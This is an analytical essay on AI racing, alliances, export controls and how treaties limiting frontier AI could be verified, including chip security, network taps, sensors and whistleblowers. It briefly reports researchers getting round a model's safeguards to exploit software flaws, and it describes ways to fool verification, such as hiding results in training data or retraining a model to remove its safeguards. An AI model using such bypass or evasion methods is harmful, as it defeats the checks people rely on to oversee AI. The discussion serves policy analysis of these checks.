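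The controls seem likely to delay a rival by some months, but not by years unless they become much tighter. They also give a country that expects to fall behind because of them more reason to consider sabotage, a drawback that advocates of dominance tend to leave out.

### Whether the leader would spend its lead on safety

America's lead over China does not automatically give American companies time to be careful. In the 2013 model, how careful the leader can be depends on its lead over its nearest competitor, and Anthropic's nearest competitors are also American. Amodei estimates that they are only a few months apart. A company that waited six months for safety would probably lose to OpenAI or Google long before it lost to China. The national lead therefore gives American companies time for caution only if something makes them slow down together.

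Anthropic unilaterally delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January 2027. Six weeks is 12% to 23% of a lead of six to 12 months. Anthropic also promised not to use a new frontier model for research on future models' capabilities during the first 14 days after training. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds this hopelessly inadequate. He supposes there may be six generations of models left before a critical point, in which case the waiting periods would total 12 weeks.

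Amodei wants Congress to require everyone to wait 60 to 90 days. If a company trained three models covered by the rule in a year, the waiting periods would total six to nine months, about as long as America's whole lead over China. The real delay would be much smaller because companies could keep using their older models for research. The rule would still probably shrink America's lead, and President Trump has rejected calls to slow down because he wants to keep that lead.

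The main weakness of the argument for dominance is that people who want a lead so that they can be careful need allies who want a lead for its own sake, and those allies won't want to give up any of it for safety. As the lead shrinks, slowing down to be careful seems more dangerous, and if it grows, a government may prefer to use it to build weapons.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that racing undermines the safety research it is supposed to support. If AI develops twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation before the next one replaces it. Much of their work also consists of testing for dangerous behaviour, which is of little use if a company will release the model whatever the result. Passing laws and negotiating with China also take time, and better models don't speed them up much.

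They summarise their case by changing the payoffs in a prisoner's dilemma one step at a time. Each number is a state's payoff, and only their ranking matters.

| Stage of the argument | Both hold back | Race alone | Both race | Hold back alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The view of those who favour racing | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Racing is riskier than they think | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Winning may not bring dominance | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
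| Cooperation brings its own benefits | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

A state with the payoffs in the third row would still race, because it loses nothing by racing if its rival holds back and does better by racing if its rival races. This is a smaller change than Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest when they write that racing is no longer the dominant strategy at that point. Only the payoffs in the last row give the state a reason to hold back, and it should do so only if it sees more than a one-in-three chance that its rival will too.

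Doubts about dominance are therefore not enough to stop a race. Cooperation must also offer some benefit beyond the absence of racing, and there must be some way to make the rival's restraint believable. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum acknowledge this when they call for verification and enforcement. They leave open what a state should do if its rival is certain to race, but they think such certainty is unrealistic, partly because a state that races makes its rival more likely to race too.

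### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States once had the kind of lead that Aschenbrenner wanted. It was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 until the Soviet Union tested a bomb on 29 August 1949. Three weeks later, CIA analysts who had not yet learned of the test still thought mid-1953 was the most likely date for a Soviet bomb. Spies had helped the Soviet Union copy the American design.

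In 1946 the United States also tried to set the terms of nuclear arms control with the Baruch Plan. The plan would have put dangerous nuclear work everywhere under an international body, and the United States would have given up its bombs once that system was running. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first, and the plan failed.

The monopoly also did not stop Moscow from blockading West Berlin in 1948. The United States had only about 50 bombs that year, and few people believed it would use them over access to a city. The monopoly may have deterred an invasion of Western Europe, though nobody knows whether Stalin was planning one. It did at least end without the preventive war that some prominent people had recommended.

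The United States used its nuclear lead mostly to build bombs rather than to improve safety, and had about 170 by the end of 1949. The precedent is imperfect, because a superintelligence might be useful in many disputes where nuclear threats are not believable, and it might prevent a rival from catching up, which the bomb did not. But US officials misjudged how long their four-year monopoly would last and failed to get the agreement they wanted, and an AI leader with a seven-month lead would have to do much better.

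### Who would restrain the winner

Even a careful state with a lasting lead could abuse its position. John Ikenberry's *After Victory* (2001) explains why some states that won major wars did not. A leading state can commit itself to institutions in which weaker states have a say, and they support it willingly in return, which takes fewer resources than ruling them by force. The United States did roughly this with its allies after 1945.

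The bargain works because the leading state needs the others. A state that could automate its economy and army would need them much less. It would also depend less on its own soldiers and taxpayers, and the need for their cooperation has always limited what governments can do. The internal politics of a likely winner therefore matter more than usual.

A dominant power may also avoid war with its rivals while fighting weaker states. Nuno Monteiro noted in 2011 that the first two decades after the Cold War made up less than 10% of American history but more than a quarter of the time the country had spent at war. None of those wars was against another great power, so Wohlforth was right about the most dangerous kind of conflict, but peace between the great powers did not protect weaker states such as Iraq.

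Allies could in principle hold a dominant state back. Whether they do depends on what alliances are actually good at.

### What alliances do

Allies combine their strength by sharing intelligence, equipment and bases, and by dividing up work that would be too expensive for one country. The Manhattan Project benefited from British scientists, but one of them, Klaus Fuchs, was passing secrets to the Soviet Union. A coalition that shares its best AI similarly has more people and sites to secure against spying.

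Alliances can also deter attack or encourage it, depending on what their members promise. Brett Ashley Leeds's *Do Alliances Deter Aggression?* (2003) examined pairs of states from 1816 to 1944. States were less likely to start a militarised dispute with a country whose allies had promised to defend it, and more likely to start one if an ally had promised to join their attack or stay neutral. A 2011 study by Jesse Johnson and Leeds, which extended the data to 2000, again found that defence pacts deterred attack, and found no sign that they made their members more aggressive.

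Governments don't pick allies at random, though. Threatened countries look for protectors, which makes alliances look more dangerous than they are, while protectors avoid hopeless cases, which makes alliances look safer than they are. Kenwick, Vasquez and Powers (2015) tried to correct for these biases by comparing the years just before and after an alliance formed, and found no general deterrent effect. Leeds and Johnson disputed their methods. The evidence favours a modest deterrent effect from defensive promises, but the question isn't settled.

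An alliance can also draw its members into other countries' wars. Germany's support for Austria-Hungary in 1914 is the standard example. In *The Myth of Entangling Alliances* (2015), Michael Beckley looked for American cases between 1948 and 2010 and found only five plausible ones, though two of them were crises over Taiwan. Great powers limit this risk by writing loopholes into their treaties and using them.

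Finally, an alliance lets a strong member restrain a weak one. Gene Gerzhoy's *Alliance Coercion and Nuclear Restraint* (2015) studied how the United States stopped West Germany from getting nuclear weapons between 1954 and 1969. Gerzhoy argues from government records that Washington had to threaten to withdraw its protection if the Germans went ahead, and promise to continue it if they didn't. The usual explanation is that American protection made a German bomb unnecessary, but Gerzhoy argues that protection alone wasn't enough because the Germans doubted it would last.

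Gerzhoy's evidence comes from one country, West Germany, which was unusually dependent on the United States because it had Soviet troops on its border and no other protector available. France faced American opposition too and tested a bomb in 1960. Gerzhoy's explanation can account for the difference, since France needed American troops less, but a single detailed case can't show how often such pressure works. The case also involves a patron restraining its client, so it provides little evidence about whether clients can restrain a patron.

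### Applying this to AI

Allies are already pooling military AI. NATO bought a version of the Maven command software in 2025. AUKUS, the security partnership of Australia, Britain and the United States, has worked on shared AI that helps patrol aircraft process data from underwater listening devices. This makes each member better at finding submarines, which gives China more reason to worry about its own. China may therefore see a project that the allies consider routine cooperation as a threat to its second-strike capability.

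Alliances are probably better at deterring missile strikes than hacks or covert sabotage. NATO has said since 2014 that a cyberattack could trigger its promise of collective defence, but that it would decide case by case. Its 32 members might not agree to treat an unexplained fire in an American data centre as an attack on them all. Leeds studied disputes that states had started openly, so her findings offer little guidance about sabotage that nobody admits to.

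Allied control of the chip supply chain is the coalition's greatest strength. The Netherlands is home to ASML, which makes essential chipmaking tools. Japan makes other essential tools and materials, South Korea makes most of the advanced memory, and Taiwan manufactures about 90% of the most advanced processors. When the Netherlands and Japan joined the American restrictions on chipmaking tools in 2023, they closed a gap that the United States couldn't have closed alone, and either country could reopen it by lifting its own restrictions.

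Taiwan shows all four effects. Its factories supply the coalition's chips, and the coalition's interest in those chips makes an American defence of the island more believable. But the United States could be drawn into a war with China over it. The export controls may make this worse in one respect, because China loses less if a war destroys the factories when it already can't buy their best chips.

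American protection has restrained Taiwan too. When the United States signed a defence treaty with Taiwan in 1954, Taiwan agreed not to use force without consulting it. The United States later pressed Taiwan to abandon a nuclear weapons programme. The treaty ended in 1980, and the United States has since deliberately left unclear whether it would fight to defend Taiwan. This ambiguity gives both Taiwan and China a reason for caution, but the policy depends on China not concluding that the United States would stay out.

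### The suspension of June 2026

On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners inside the United States and the company's own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official had confirmed that the Commerce Department sent the order in a letter.

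The US export controls on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models cut off Americans as well as foreigners, though people often describe them as a ban on foreigners. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic’s Fable and Mythos models* traces the order to researchers at Amazon, who had got round Fable's safeguards and used it to find and exploit software flaws. Anthropic replied that other public models could find the same flaws.

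The US controls made no exception for allies. NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency lost access without notice, and when Britain asked for an exemption, it was told there was "zero chance", according to The Next Web (2026). These allies had been using Mythos to find and repair weaknesses in their systems. Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026) reported that around 100 American organisations regained access to Mythos first. The government lifted the controls on 30 June and Fable returned worldwide the next day, but Anthropic was still negotiating wider access to Mythos for foreign partners. The Commerce Department can withdraw access again, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026).

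The episode lasted less than three weeks and probably did little practical harm, but it did more damage to the idea of a coalition whose leader shares the benefits. In Gerzhoy's account, a threat to withdraw protection works because the ally can keep that protection by complying. Britain could do nothing to get Mythos back, so the order gave it no incentive to comply and a good reason to look for alternatives.

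Britain had been through this in 1946, when the US Congress cut off nuclear cooperation with other countries, even though British scientists had helped to build the bomb. Within months, the British government decided to build its own bomb, which it tested in 1952. The reaction in 2026 was similar, at least in words. AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026) lists politicians from the centre to the far right who called for European "AI sovereignty", and French leaders wanted more support for the AI company Mistral.

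Europe will struggle to turn this into a frontier model, because it is short of computing power and would have to buy American chips to get more. If it succeeded, the race would have one more competitor. Governments that only want a reliable supply of AI could instead spend the money on good open models, many of which are Chinese.

### A cartel of suppliers

The "AI cartel" that Vaynman and Volpe propose could agree on standards and also enforce them. Few countries can make the most advanced chips or models, so a small group could deny them to anyone who refused the rules.

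The closest precedent is the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which exporters of nuclear technology formed after India's test in 1974. France later cancelled sales of plants that could have produced plutonium in South Korea and Pakistan, but West Germany went ahead with a large deal with Brazil. Such uneven restraint is roughly what one would expect of a cartel, since each member gains when the others hold back but loses money when it does so itself. The group slowed the spread of nuclear weapons but did not prevent it.

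The founding members of that group included the Soviet Union. Washington and Moscow disagreed about nearly everything, but neither wanted more nuclear powers. An AI cartel without China would amount to Amodei's coalition, and Beijing would respond to it as such. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes the Chinese newspaper Global Times describing even Amodei's call for a slowdown as an attempt to preserve Washington's "monopolistic hegemony".

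A cartel that included China might at least keep the most dangerous models away from terrorists and small states, which both governments should want. But to stop racing each other, the two governments would also need limits on themselves, and a suppliers' group has no obvious way to enforce those against its two largest members.

### Coalitions of middle powers

Other countries could try to restrain both leading states. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) recommends that middle powers use the United Nations' talks on AI as a basis for cooperation, so that they can build AI with limited resources and prepare for a shared crisis. That would make them less vulnerable, but it wouldn't slow anyone down, and Chatham House accepts that serious global rules have no chance of success without the United States.

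In 2025, Amadori and colleagues published a more ambitious proposal, in which middle powers would agree to ban superintelligence and use trade pressure to get the superpowers to join. In principle they have the means, because ASML's machines and South Korean memory are essential to both American and Chinese AI companies. If the Dutch and South Korean governments withheld them from any developer that refused inspection, frontier AI development would slow, though not immediately, because the companies already have huge numbers of chips.

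The countries with this leverage are mostly the ones least able to use it, because they depend on American protection. South Korea, Japan and Taiwan rely on the United States to protect them from nuclear-armed neighbours, and the Netherlands relies on NATO. An American president could respond to an embargo by threatening to leave them undefended. Gerzhoy describes the same method, but here it would be used against allies who want restraint. Countries that are safer from attack, such as Brazil, have much less to withhold.

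A coalition would do better to ask for something Washington could accept without feeling it had lost the race. It might make future sales of chipmaking machines conditional on the chipmakers' customers admitting outside evaluators. No government has tried this, though Anthropic and OpenAI have already promised to admit such evaluators. The Dutch government has restricted ASML's exports at Washington's request, but refusing an American customer would be a much harder decision.

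## Verification of limits on military and frontier AI

Any treaty between Washington and Beijing limiting AI would need inspectors who can tell whether a developer is obeying the rules. So would a coalition that sold chipmaking machines only to customers who accept inspection. Inspectors have decades of practice with missiles, but most of the tools they would need for AI don't exist yet.

### What an inspector must establish

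Suppose two governments agree that nobody may release a frontier model until it has passed certain safety tests. Each company declares, in confidence, which large data centres it owns and what it did with them. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide the inspector's job into four checks:

- The declared work happened as described, so the model really came from the stated code and data.
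- The declared work obeyed the rules.
- The declared data centres did no other large job on the side.
- There are no hidden data centres.

A violator will choose the method of cheating that is least likely to be caught. If inspectors would catch 95% of false declarations but only 30% of hidden data centres, a sensible violator would build a hidden data centre, and the whole system would have only about a 30% chance of detecting the violation.

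Baker and colleagues cover only work that uses thousands of advanced chips for several months. Smaller jobs are hard to distinguish from measurement error, and looking for them would mean intruding on ordinary businesses and even home computers. They also leave open whether the rules themselves are adequate. An inspector might prove that a model scored below the limit on a bioweapons knowledge test, but the model could still be dangerous if the test was poor.

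### Why arms control is rare

Two rivals that are both arming could save a lot of money by agreeing to arm less. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that one reason they don't is that the inspections needed to verify an agreement are themselves dangerous. An inspector who walks around a base to confirm that it holds no banned missiles also learns how to attack the base. Coe and Vaynman consider the usual explanation, that each rival fears the other will cheat, incomplete because a state can prove that it isn't cheating by allowing inspections.

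In their model, one state might arm in secret and the other monitors it. Arming costs k in each period and succeeds with probability λ. If it hasn't succeeded yet, monitoring detects the attempt with probability τ. S is the largest reward that the monitoring state can offer for compliance, and G is what the cheat gains if the arming succeeds. Leaving out the discount on future payoffs, a state keeps the deal if:

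[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ λG − k

The left side is the reward the cheat can expect to lose, either because its new weapon becomes known or because monitoring finds the programme first. The right side is what it can expect to gain. The table uses S = 4 and k = 0.2.

| Chance that arming succeeds in one period (λ) | Gain from success (G) | Lowest detection rate that deters cheating (τ) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 11% |
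| 10% | 20 | 39% |
| 20% | 20 | 94% |

The last row is the main worry for AI, because monitoring would have to be nearly perfect if a secret project could succeed quickly and give its owner a decisive advantage.

Coe and Vaynman show that if monitoring were harmless, an arms control deal would always be possible, however great the temptation to cheat, because a state that could arm quickly under the deal could arm just as quickly without it. But monitoring also helps the monitoring state to fight. Beyond some level of openness, that state would rather use what it has learned to fight than keep the deal. No deal can work if catching cheats requires more openness than that, a problem called the transparency-security trade-off.

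Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships, which took years to build in the open and which spies could easily count. Limits on armies and air forces would have needed inspectors, and Britain objected, partly because inspectors would have seen how few weapons it had. The head of the British navy worried about revealing the "bareness of the cupboard", since France was relying on Britain's promise to defend it against Germany.

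Coe and Vaynman find the same problem in Iraq after 1990 and in the Cold War. They calculate that the arms races in their three cases account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. The cases are therefore important, but the trade-off may not have caused all of that spending, since some of the rivals might have kept arming even if inspection had been perfectly safe.

The trade-off between verification and security is probably worse for AI than for missiles in one respect. An inspector who copies a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, has the model itself, while an inspector who sees a missile gains only information about it. Inspectors would also learn where the data centres are and how they get their power, which would help with the kind of sabotage Hendrycks and colleagues describe. Baker and colleagues worry less about this, since the superpowers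 told each other where their nuclear bases were. But both superpowers also had missile submarines that stayed hidden, and AI companies have no comparable reserve of data centres.

### Telling military uses from civilian ones

Vaynman and Volpe, who proposed an AI cartel two years later, examined 24 military technologies in *Dual Use Deception* (2023) to see which ones states had managed to control. Nearly all of the technologies also had civilian uses, so civilian uses couldn't by themselves explain why states had controlled some and not others. Vaynman and Volpe focused on two properties.

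Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell a military use from a civilian one. It depends on what the technology looks like, how states build and deploy it, and how fast they can convert the civilian version. Integration is how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology. When a technology is widely used, inspectors come across many secrets unrelated to the treaty.

| | Narrow range of uses | Wide range of uses |
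|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Long-range missiles: few obstacles to a deal | Warships and aircraft: inspectors might see too much, but states need less inspection |
| **Hard to tell apart** | Nuclear technology: inspection has to be intrusive, but states can tolerate it | Drones, cyberweapons and space weapons: almost no deals |

Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom right corner a "dead zone". They rated the technologies themselves, already knowing which ones states had limited, so the pattern may look neater than it would if an outsider had done the rating. Still, it fits the record and explains why states accepted inspectors in nuclear plants but couldn't agree on anti-satellite weapons.

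A technology's position in the table can also change. In the 1920s, governments despaired of limiting air forces because a factory that made passenger planes could soon make bombers. Modern combat aircraft are much easier to tell apart from civilian ones. This gives some support to Vaynman and Volpe's later idea of deliberately making military AI distinguishable from civilian AI. But aircraft became distinct because specialised ones fought better, and the same may not happen with AI.

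Katzke and Futerman are more hopeful about the most advanced systems. They argue that a superintelligence project would be easy to distinguish from civilian AI and would be separate from the rest of the economy, which would put it in the same category as long-range missiles. That might be true of a secret government laboratory, but it is much less true of the companies now at the frontier, which use the same kinds of chips to train their next model and to serve millions of customers. An inspector could see that such a company was training a very large model, but would have trouble telling whether it was a forbidden superintelligence or a commercial office assistant.

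### What past inspections achieved

The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles succeeded because negotiators found a way to make inspections less intrusive. Satellites alone couldn't verify limits on these missiles, which sat on mobile launchers that could move at night. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections of any missile site at any time. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials gradually realised that they couldn't accept their own proposal either, because it would have let Soviet inspectors into sensitive American factories.

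In 1986 the Americans began to consider a more modest approach, and later proposed access to a single missile factory. A sensor there could show whether a missile leaving the factory was of the banned type, without revealing the technical details of other missiles. The Soviet Union could still have hidden some violations, but it could not have been very confident of succeeding. By 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles.

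The reasons were political as well as technological. According to Coe and Vaynman, Soviet leaders had concluded that their generals opposed inspection mostly to hide waste and incompetence. Vaynman argues in a 2026 book that domestic upheaval, such as a change of leader, can make agreements with intensive inspection possible. Gorbachev took power in 1985, between the failed talks and the successful ones, and better sensors might have achieved little under his predecessors.

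The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned biological weapons but provided for no inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then expanded its biological weapons programme, much of it inside Biopreparat, an organisation that officially did civilian research. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed the deaths on contaminated meat. Western governments suspected a violation but couldn't prove it. They didn't get a detailed account from inside the programme until 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain.

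Inspections might not have caught the Soviet biological weapons programme even if the Biological Weapons Convention had allowed them. The equipment that grows bacteria for a vaccine can also grow them for a weapon, and inspectors would have had a very large country to search. But because the treaty gave no one the right to inspect, Soviet leaders had little to fear from it.

Iraq had the opposite problem. It had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but couldn't convince the United States. Inspectors wanted to visit the office that had hidden Iraq's weapons, but that office also protected Saddam Hussein. He had reason to fear inspections, because the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to contact people plotting a coup. Iraq obstructed the inspectors, American officials took this as proof of guilt, and the United States invaded in 2003.

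One remedy is a neutral inspectorate that reports only whether a state is complying. The inspectors in Iraq worked for the United Nations, but their formal neutrality was not enough to prevent spying. If American or Chinese spies joined an AI inspectorate, even an honest company would have good reason to keep the inspectors out.

The United States and Russia no longer have a treaty that lets them inspect each other's nuclear forces. New START allowed up to 18 inspections a year. It was due to expire on 5 February 2021, but the Biden administration extended it for five years without conditions, according to CSBA's *Future of Arms Control In Its Past*. Russia suspended its part in the treaty's transparency process a year after it invaded Ukraine, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control*. The treaty expired in February 2026, about three years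 after that cooperation ended.

This matters for AI because inspection depends partly on practice, and the people who know how to escort a foreign inspector through a secret building without causing a dispute are retiring. China, which any serious AI agreement would have to include, never joined either missile treaty.

### Six layers of verification for large-scale AI

Baker and colleagues propose six ways, or "layers", of monitoring large data centres. Each layer could in principle cover all four of the inspector's checks, so one can catch what another misses.

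| Layer | What it observes | What it may expose |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chips | The code, data and models that the chips run | All of these, if the security fails |
| Network taps | Data passing between chips | Parts of the model and its data |
| Physical sensors | Power use, heat and electromagnetic signals | The model, code and data that inspectors need to check the readings |
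| Whistleblowers | Violations that employees report | Trade secrets that employees add to their reports |
| Interviews | Inconsistencies in employees' answers | Trade secrets in a careless answer |
| National intelligence | Whatever spies, hackers and intercepted messages reveal | Almost anything, including unrelated military secrets |

#### Security features in the chips

Secure boot lets a chip start only with approved basic software. That software could sign a certificate for each job, recording which code and data produced a model. A related feature, Confidential Computing, is meant to let an inspector test a model without seeing it, and without the company seeing the test. Nvidia, Huawei and Google have built or announced versions of Confidential Computing. The UK AI Security Institute has used some of these tools in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy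 software.

Such features probably wouldn't stop a determined government. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module that had a high security rating. Intel counted 55 flaws found in 2024 in its own and AMD's security technologies of this kind. A chipmaker could also build in a back door, so American inspectors would have to trust Huawei and Chinese inspectors would have to trust Nvidia. If the chips proved insecure, replacing four million of them at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

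#### Network taps

A network tap is a separate device that records a random sample of the data passing between chips. Inspectors compare the sample with what the declared job should produce. The device can be simple enough for both sides to take apart and check. Operators can attach some versions to chips they already own.

Inspectors who tap a data centre's network can't read encrypted traffic unless the operator hands over the keys. A tap between servers also misses what happens inside each server, and capturing everything would require new hardware next to the chips. In 2025 researchers still had no complete method for proving from the traffic that a data centre had run only the declared job. Funders gave $4.1 million in 2024 for research on one leading design, less than the price of 150 AI chips at $30,000 each.

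#### Physical sensors

Power meters can show how hard the chips are working, but not what they are computing. Inspectors would therefore also repeat randomly chosen parts of the declared training on a small "trusted cluster" and check whether they get the same results. The inspectors would own and guard the cluster's computers, while the company would control what information leaves the building.

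A cheater could hide finished results inside the training data, so that a repeat of the declared training appears to work even though the original never took place. They could also add useless steps to their code to account for extra power use. Baker and colleagues list developing reliable tests for such tricks as an unsolved problem. Keeping errors small would require about one sensor per chip, which means making and installing millions of them. Using fewer sensors would be cheaper but would make cheating easier to hide.

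#### Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence

Building a frontier model takes many people, so a large violation needs accomplices. OpenAI named 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google named 1,254 to Gemini. Baker and colleagues propose that employees regularly visit an office controlled by the inspectors. Everyone would stay for the same length of time, so the company couldn't tell who had reported something. Interviews could also catch people who have agreed to lie but haven't agreed on the details.

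States can use their own intelligence agencies to check compliance without the other side's permission. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear plants, has often learned of violations from these agencies. But evidence from spies is hard to show to third parties, and spying can ruin inspections, as it did in Iraq.

These three layers are the closest to ready because they need little new technology. A small, loyal and closely watched team could defeat them, and such a team can be smaller as AI takes over more engineering. Even a large team may keep quiet. Biopreparat employed thousands of people, but about 15 years passed before Pasechnik defected.

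#### Using the layers together

If each of the six verification layers had a 40% chance of detecting a violation, and the layers were fully independent, at least one would detect it about 95% of the time. For the three layers that rely on people (the whistleblower office, interviews and spies), the figure would be 78%. The 40% is invented for illustration, and the assumption of independence is doubtful. If one loyal team can fool all three of the layers that rely on people, together they are hardly better than one.

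The layers can also strengthen each other, because tampering with chips takes engineers, and an engineer might report it. Baker and colleagues mention asylum and rewards, but they put too little weight on the fact that this works only where people can survive talking. A Chinese engineer who reported a secret military project to foreign inspectors would be taking a far greater risk than an American one who reported a company.

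Detecting hidden data centres remains the hardest part of verification. Inspectors could track a sample of chips from the factory to the scrapyard, but smugglers have already taken many chips into China, perhaps 140,000 in 2024 alone, and it is not known who holds them. Baker and colleagues count a few thousand chips as a large cluster, so an agreement would begin with enough missing chips for dozens of large clusters. More efficient chips and training methods will also keep reducing the size of the data centre a violator needs to hide, which limits how long any agreement can last.

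### A data centre whose records disagree

Baker and colleagues give formulas for comparing a data centre's activity with its declared work. Here is an invented case. A company declares 10,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second, and says it used them for 90 days to train one model. The inspectors find the following:

| Evidence | Result |
|---|---|
| Delivery records | 11,000 chips arrived |
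| Count in the building | 10,000 chips |
| Power meters | All 10,000 chips were busy for 90 days, which is 21.6 million chip-hours |
| Training record | 2.7 × 10²⁵ operations |

No company gets the full theoretical speed out of its chips, because the chips spend much of their time waiting for data. Reaching about half that speed is a good result in training. At half speed, a chip performs 1.8 × 10¹⁸ operations an hour, so the declared model needed 15 million chip-hours. The other 6.6 million chip-hours are unexplained and would be enough to run about 3,000 chips on a secret project for the whole 90 days.

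The company says its software was inefficient. If its chips ran at 35% of their theoretical speed rather than 50%, the declared model would account for almost all of the missing time. This explanation is quite believable, so the case depends on whether the engineers lied or wrote inefficient software.

The inspectors could run part of the company's code on their trusted cluster. If it reaches 50%, the company would have to explain why. If it reaches only 35%, the inspectors would still have to check that nobody deliberately slowed it down. Power use would help, since a secret project would probably draw power in a different pattern from the declared one. The inspectors could also ask the engineers separately how fast the training went, before explaining the reason for the question.

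The missing 1,000 chips might be broken, in storage or in another building. They are too few to count as a large cluster by themselves, but a company could combine them with stolen time on the other 10,000. Baker and colleagues suggest stricter limits for each check, so that several small violations can't add up to a large one.

If doubts remain, the inspectors can ask for clarification, investigate further, demand a temporary pause or recommend a partial penalty. At each step, an honest company has to reveal more of its code to clear itself, and a company that refuses may be hiding a violation or protecting its best ideas.

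Someone also has to act when verification finds a violation. NIPP (2026), an American defence think tank sceptical of arms control, argues that Washington is usually reluctant to confront violators because it wants to protect the agreement. The history of the intermediate-range missile treaty partly supports this. The United States publicly accused Russia of a violation in 2014 but didn't withdraw until 2019. A five-year delay might be tolerable for one type of missile, but frontier AI would go through many generations in that time. The missile was also a much clearer case than a gap of 15 percentage points in software efficiency would be.

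### Why a drone is harder to inspect than a data centre

Training a frontier model leaves traces because it requires deliveries, power lines, a large staff and months of work. Violating a limit on a drone's autonomy leaves almost no traces.

An inspector could confirm that every drone in a warehouse requires human approval before each strike, but the army could remove that requirement from all of them the next day with a software update. Nobody could convert an SS-20 into a different missile overnight that way.

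Letting inspectors read the software would also be very risky for its owner, because the code shows how the drone recognises targets and communicates, which is what an enemy needs to know to fool or jam it. The army would give up a lot of security for an assurance that might last a day. This is why drones belong in Vaynman and Volpe's dead zone, and it is one reason diplomats have mostly discussed norms for autonomous weapons rather than inspections.

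Secure boot could make a drone refuse any software update that both governments hadn't signed, but no army would want to ask its enemy for permission to fix a bug during a war. Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann suggested in 2013 that armed forces keep sealed records of each attack so they could later prove a human had made the decision. This is more practical because it doesn't reveal the software in advance. The records would help a state that wants to prove its innocence, but a guilty state could claim they had been lost in the fighting.

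Limits on a drone's size, range or explosive load would be easier to check, as would limits on the number of drones near a border. They wouldn't stop anyone from making drones autonomous, but they would reduce the damage from their errors.

After a frontier model has passed its tests, a company can retrain it slightly to remove its safeguards, which takes far less computing than the original training. Baker and colleagues say that inspectors might be able to verify a rule covering 90% of a model's training data, but not necessarily one covering all of it, because training on the remainder could take very little computing. Network taps or security features in chips might eventually track every copy of a model, but neither is close to ready for that. Current verification methods are therefore best suited to limits on how much training a state does. A promise never to adapt a permitted model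 for choosing targets would be almost as hard to check as the software in a drone.

### Should AI researchers lead?

Fujimoto and Benz argued in June 2026 that AI researchers must take a leading role in arms-control research. Their best argument is about evidence. Experts can settle an argument about a missile with a neutron measurement because any trained expert can repeat it. The closest equivalent for AI is mechanistic interpretability, in which researchers try to break a neural network down into parts that people can understand. Fujimoto and Benz judge that its results are not yet conclusive enough for all experts to accept, a problem that diplomats cannot fix.

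They are right that arms-control specialists can't do this work alone, but "leading" is too strong. Many of the unsolved problems that Baker and colleagues list concern secure chips, sealed servers and trustworthy sensors, and they consider computer security experience especially useful. People with the right skills are scarce. One academic they interviewed thought there were only 100 to 200 hardware security researchers in the United States, including graduate students.

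Many of the best AI researchers work for the companies that inspectors would visit. They are valuable because they know where a cheat would hide a training run, but they shouldn't have the final say on how closely inspectors examine their employers. The nuclear physicists who advised on test bans had a similar conflict of interest, and governments dealt with it by consulting several groups of them.

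Fujimoto and Benz also define the field too loosely. They call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction a prominent example of military AI arms control, although it relies on threats of sabotage and needs no agreed limits. Sabotage research involves finding ways into a rival's data centre without its consent. Few governments would give access to people who did that work while also developing ways to let rivals in safely for verification.

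A more sensible division of labor would have AI researchers lead the work on testing models and detecting fake training records, security engineers build the verification devices, and former inspectors decide what a visitor needs to see. They don't have to wait for a treaty. The outside evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI have agreed to admit could start by testing whether power meter readings can be used to distinguish a secret project from bad software.

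## How long an agreement can hold against secret violation

Detecting a violation does not undo it. Iklé (1960), in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, argued that the risk of detection deters a state only if the state expects the consequences to outweigh the gains from cheating. Suppose inspectors discover in June that a country has been secretly training a forbidden model since January. The country's rival has six months to respond if the model will be ready in December, but if it was ready in April, the country had already won the race before the inspectors found out.

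A breakout is a secret or sudden advance beyond agreed limits. The response window is the time in which another state can still act effectively against it. Inspectors have to find the breakout early enough in that window for a government to act.

### A pause between a leader and a follower

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, calculates how the response window changes during a pause in AI development. In this model, two countries agree to stop improving their best AI for 36 months, but they continue safety research and keep adding chips. The leader is six months ahead when the pause begins. The main danger is that the follower secretly keeps improving its AI.

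The follower progresses through its own research and through diffusion, the spread of knowledge from the leader. Diffusion closes a fixed share of the remaining gap each month, so it slows as the gap shrinks.

In the simplest version, the gap is G, the follower's own research covers a distance a each month, and diffusion closes a share δ of the gap. If the leader stands still, the follower catches up after this many months:

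T = (1/δ) × ln(1 + δG/a)

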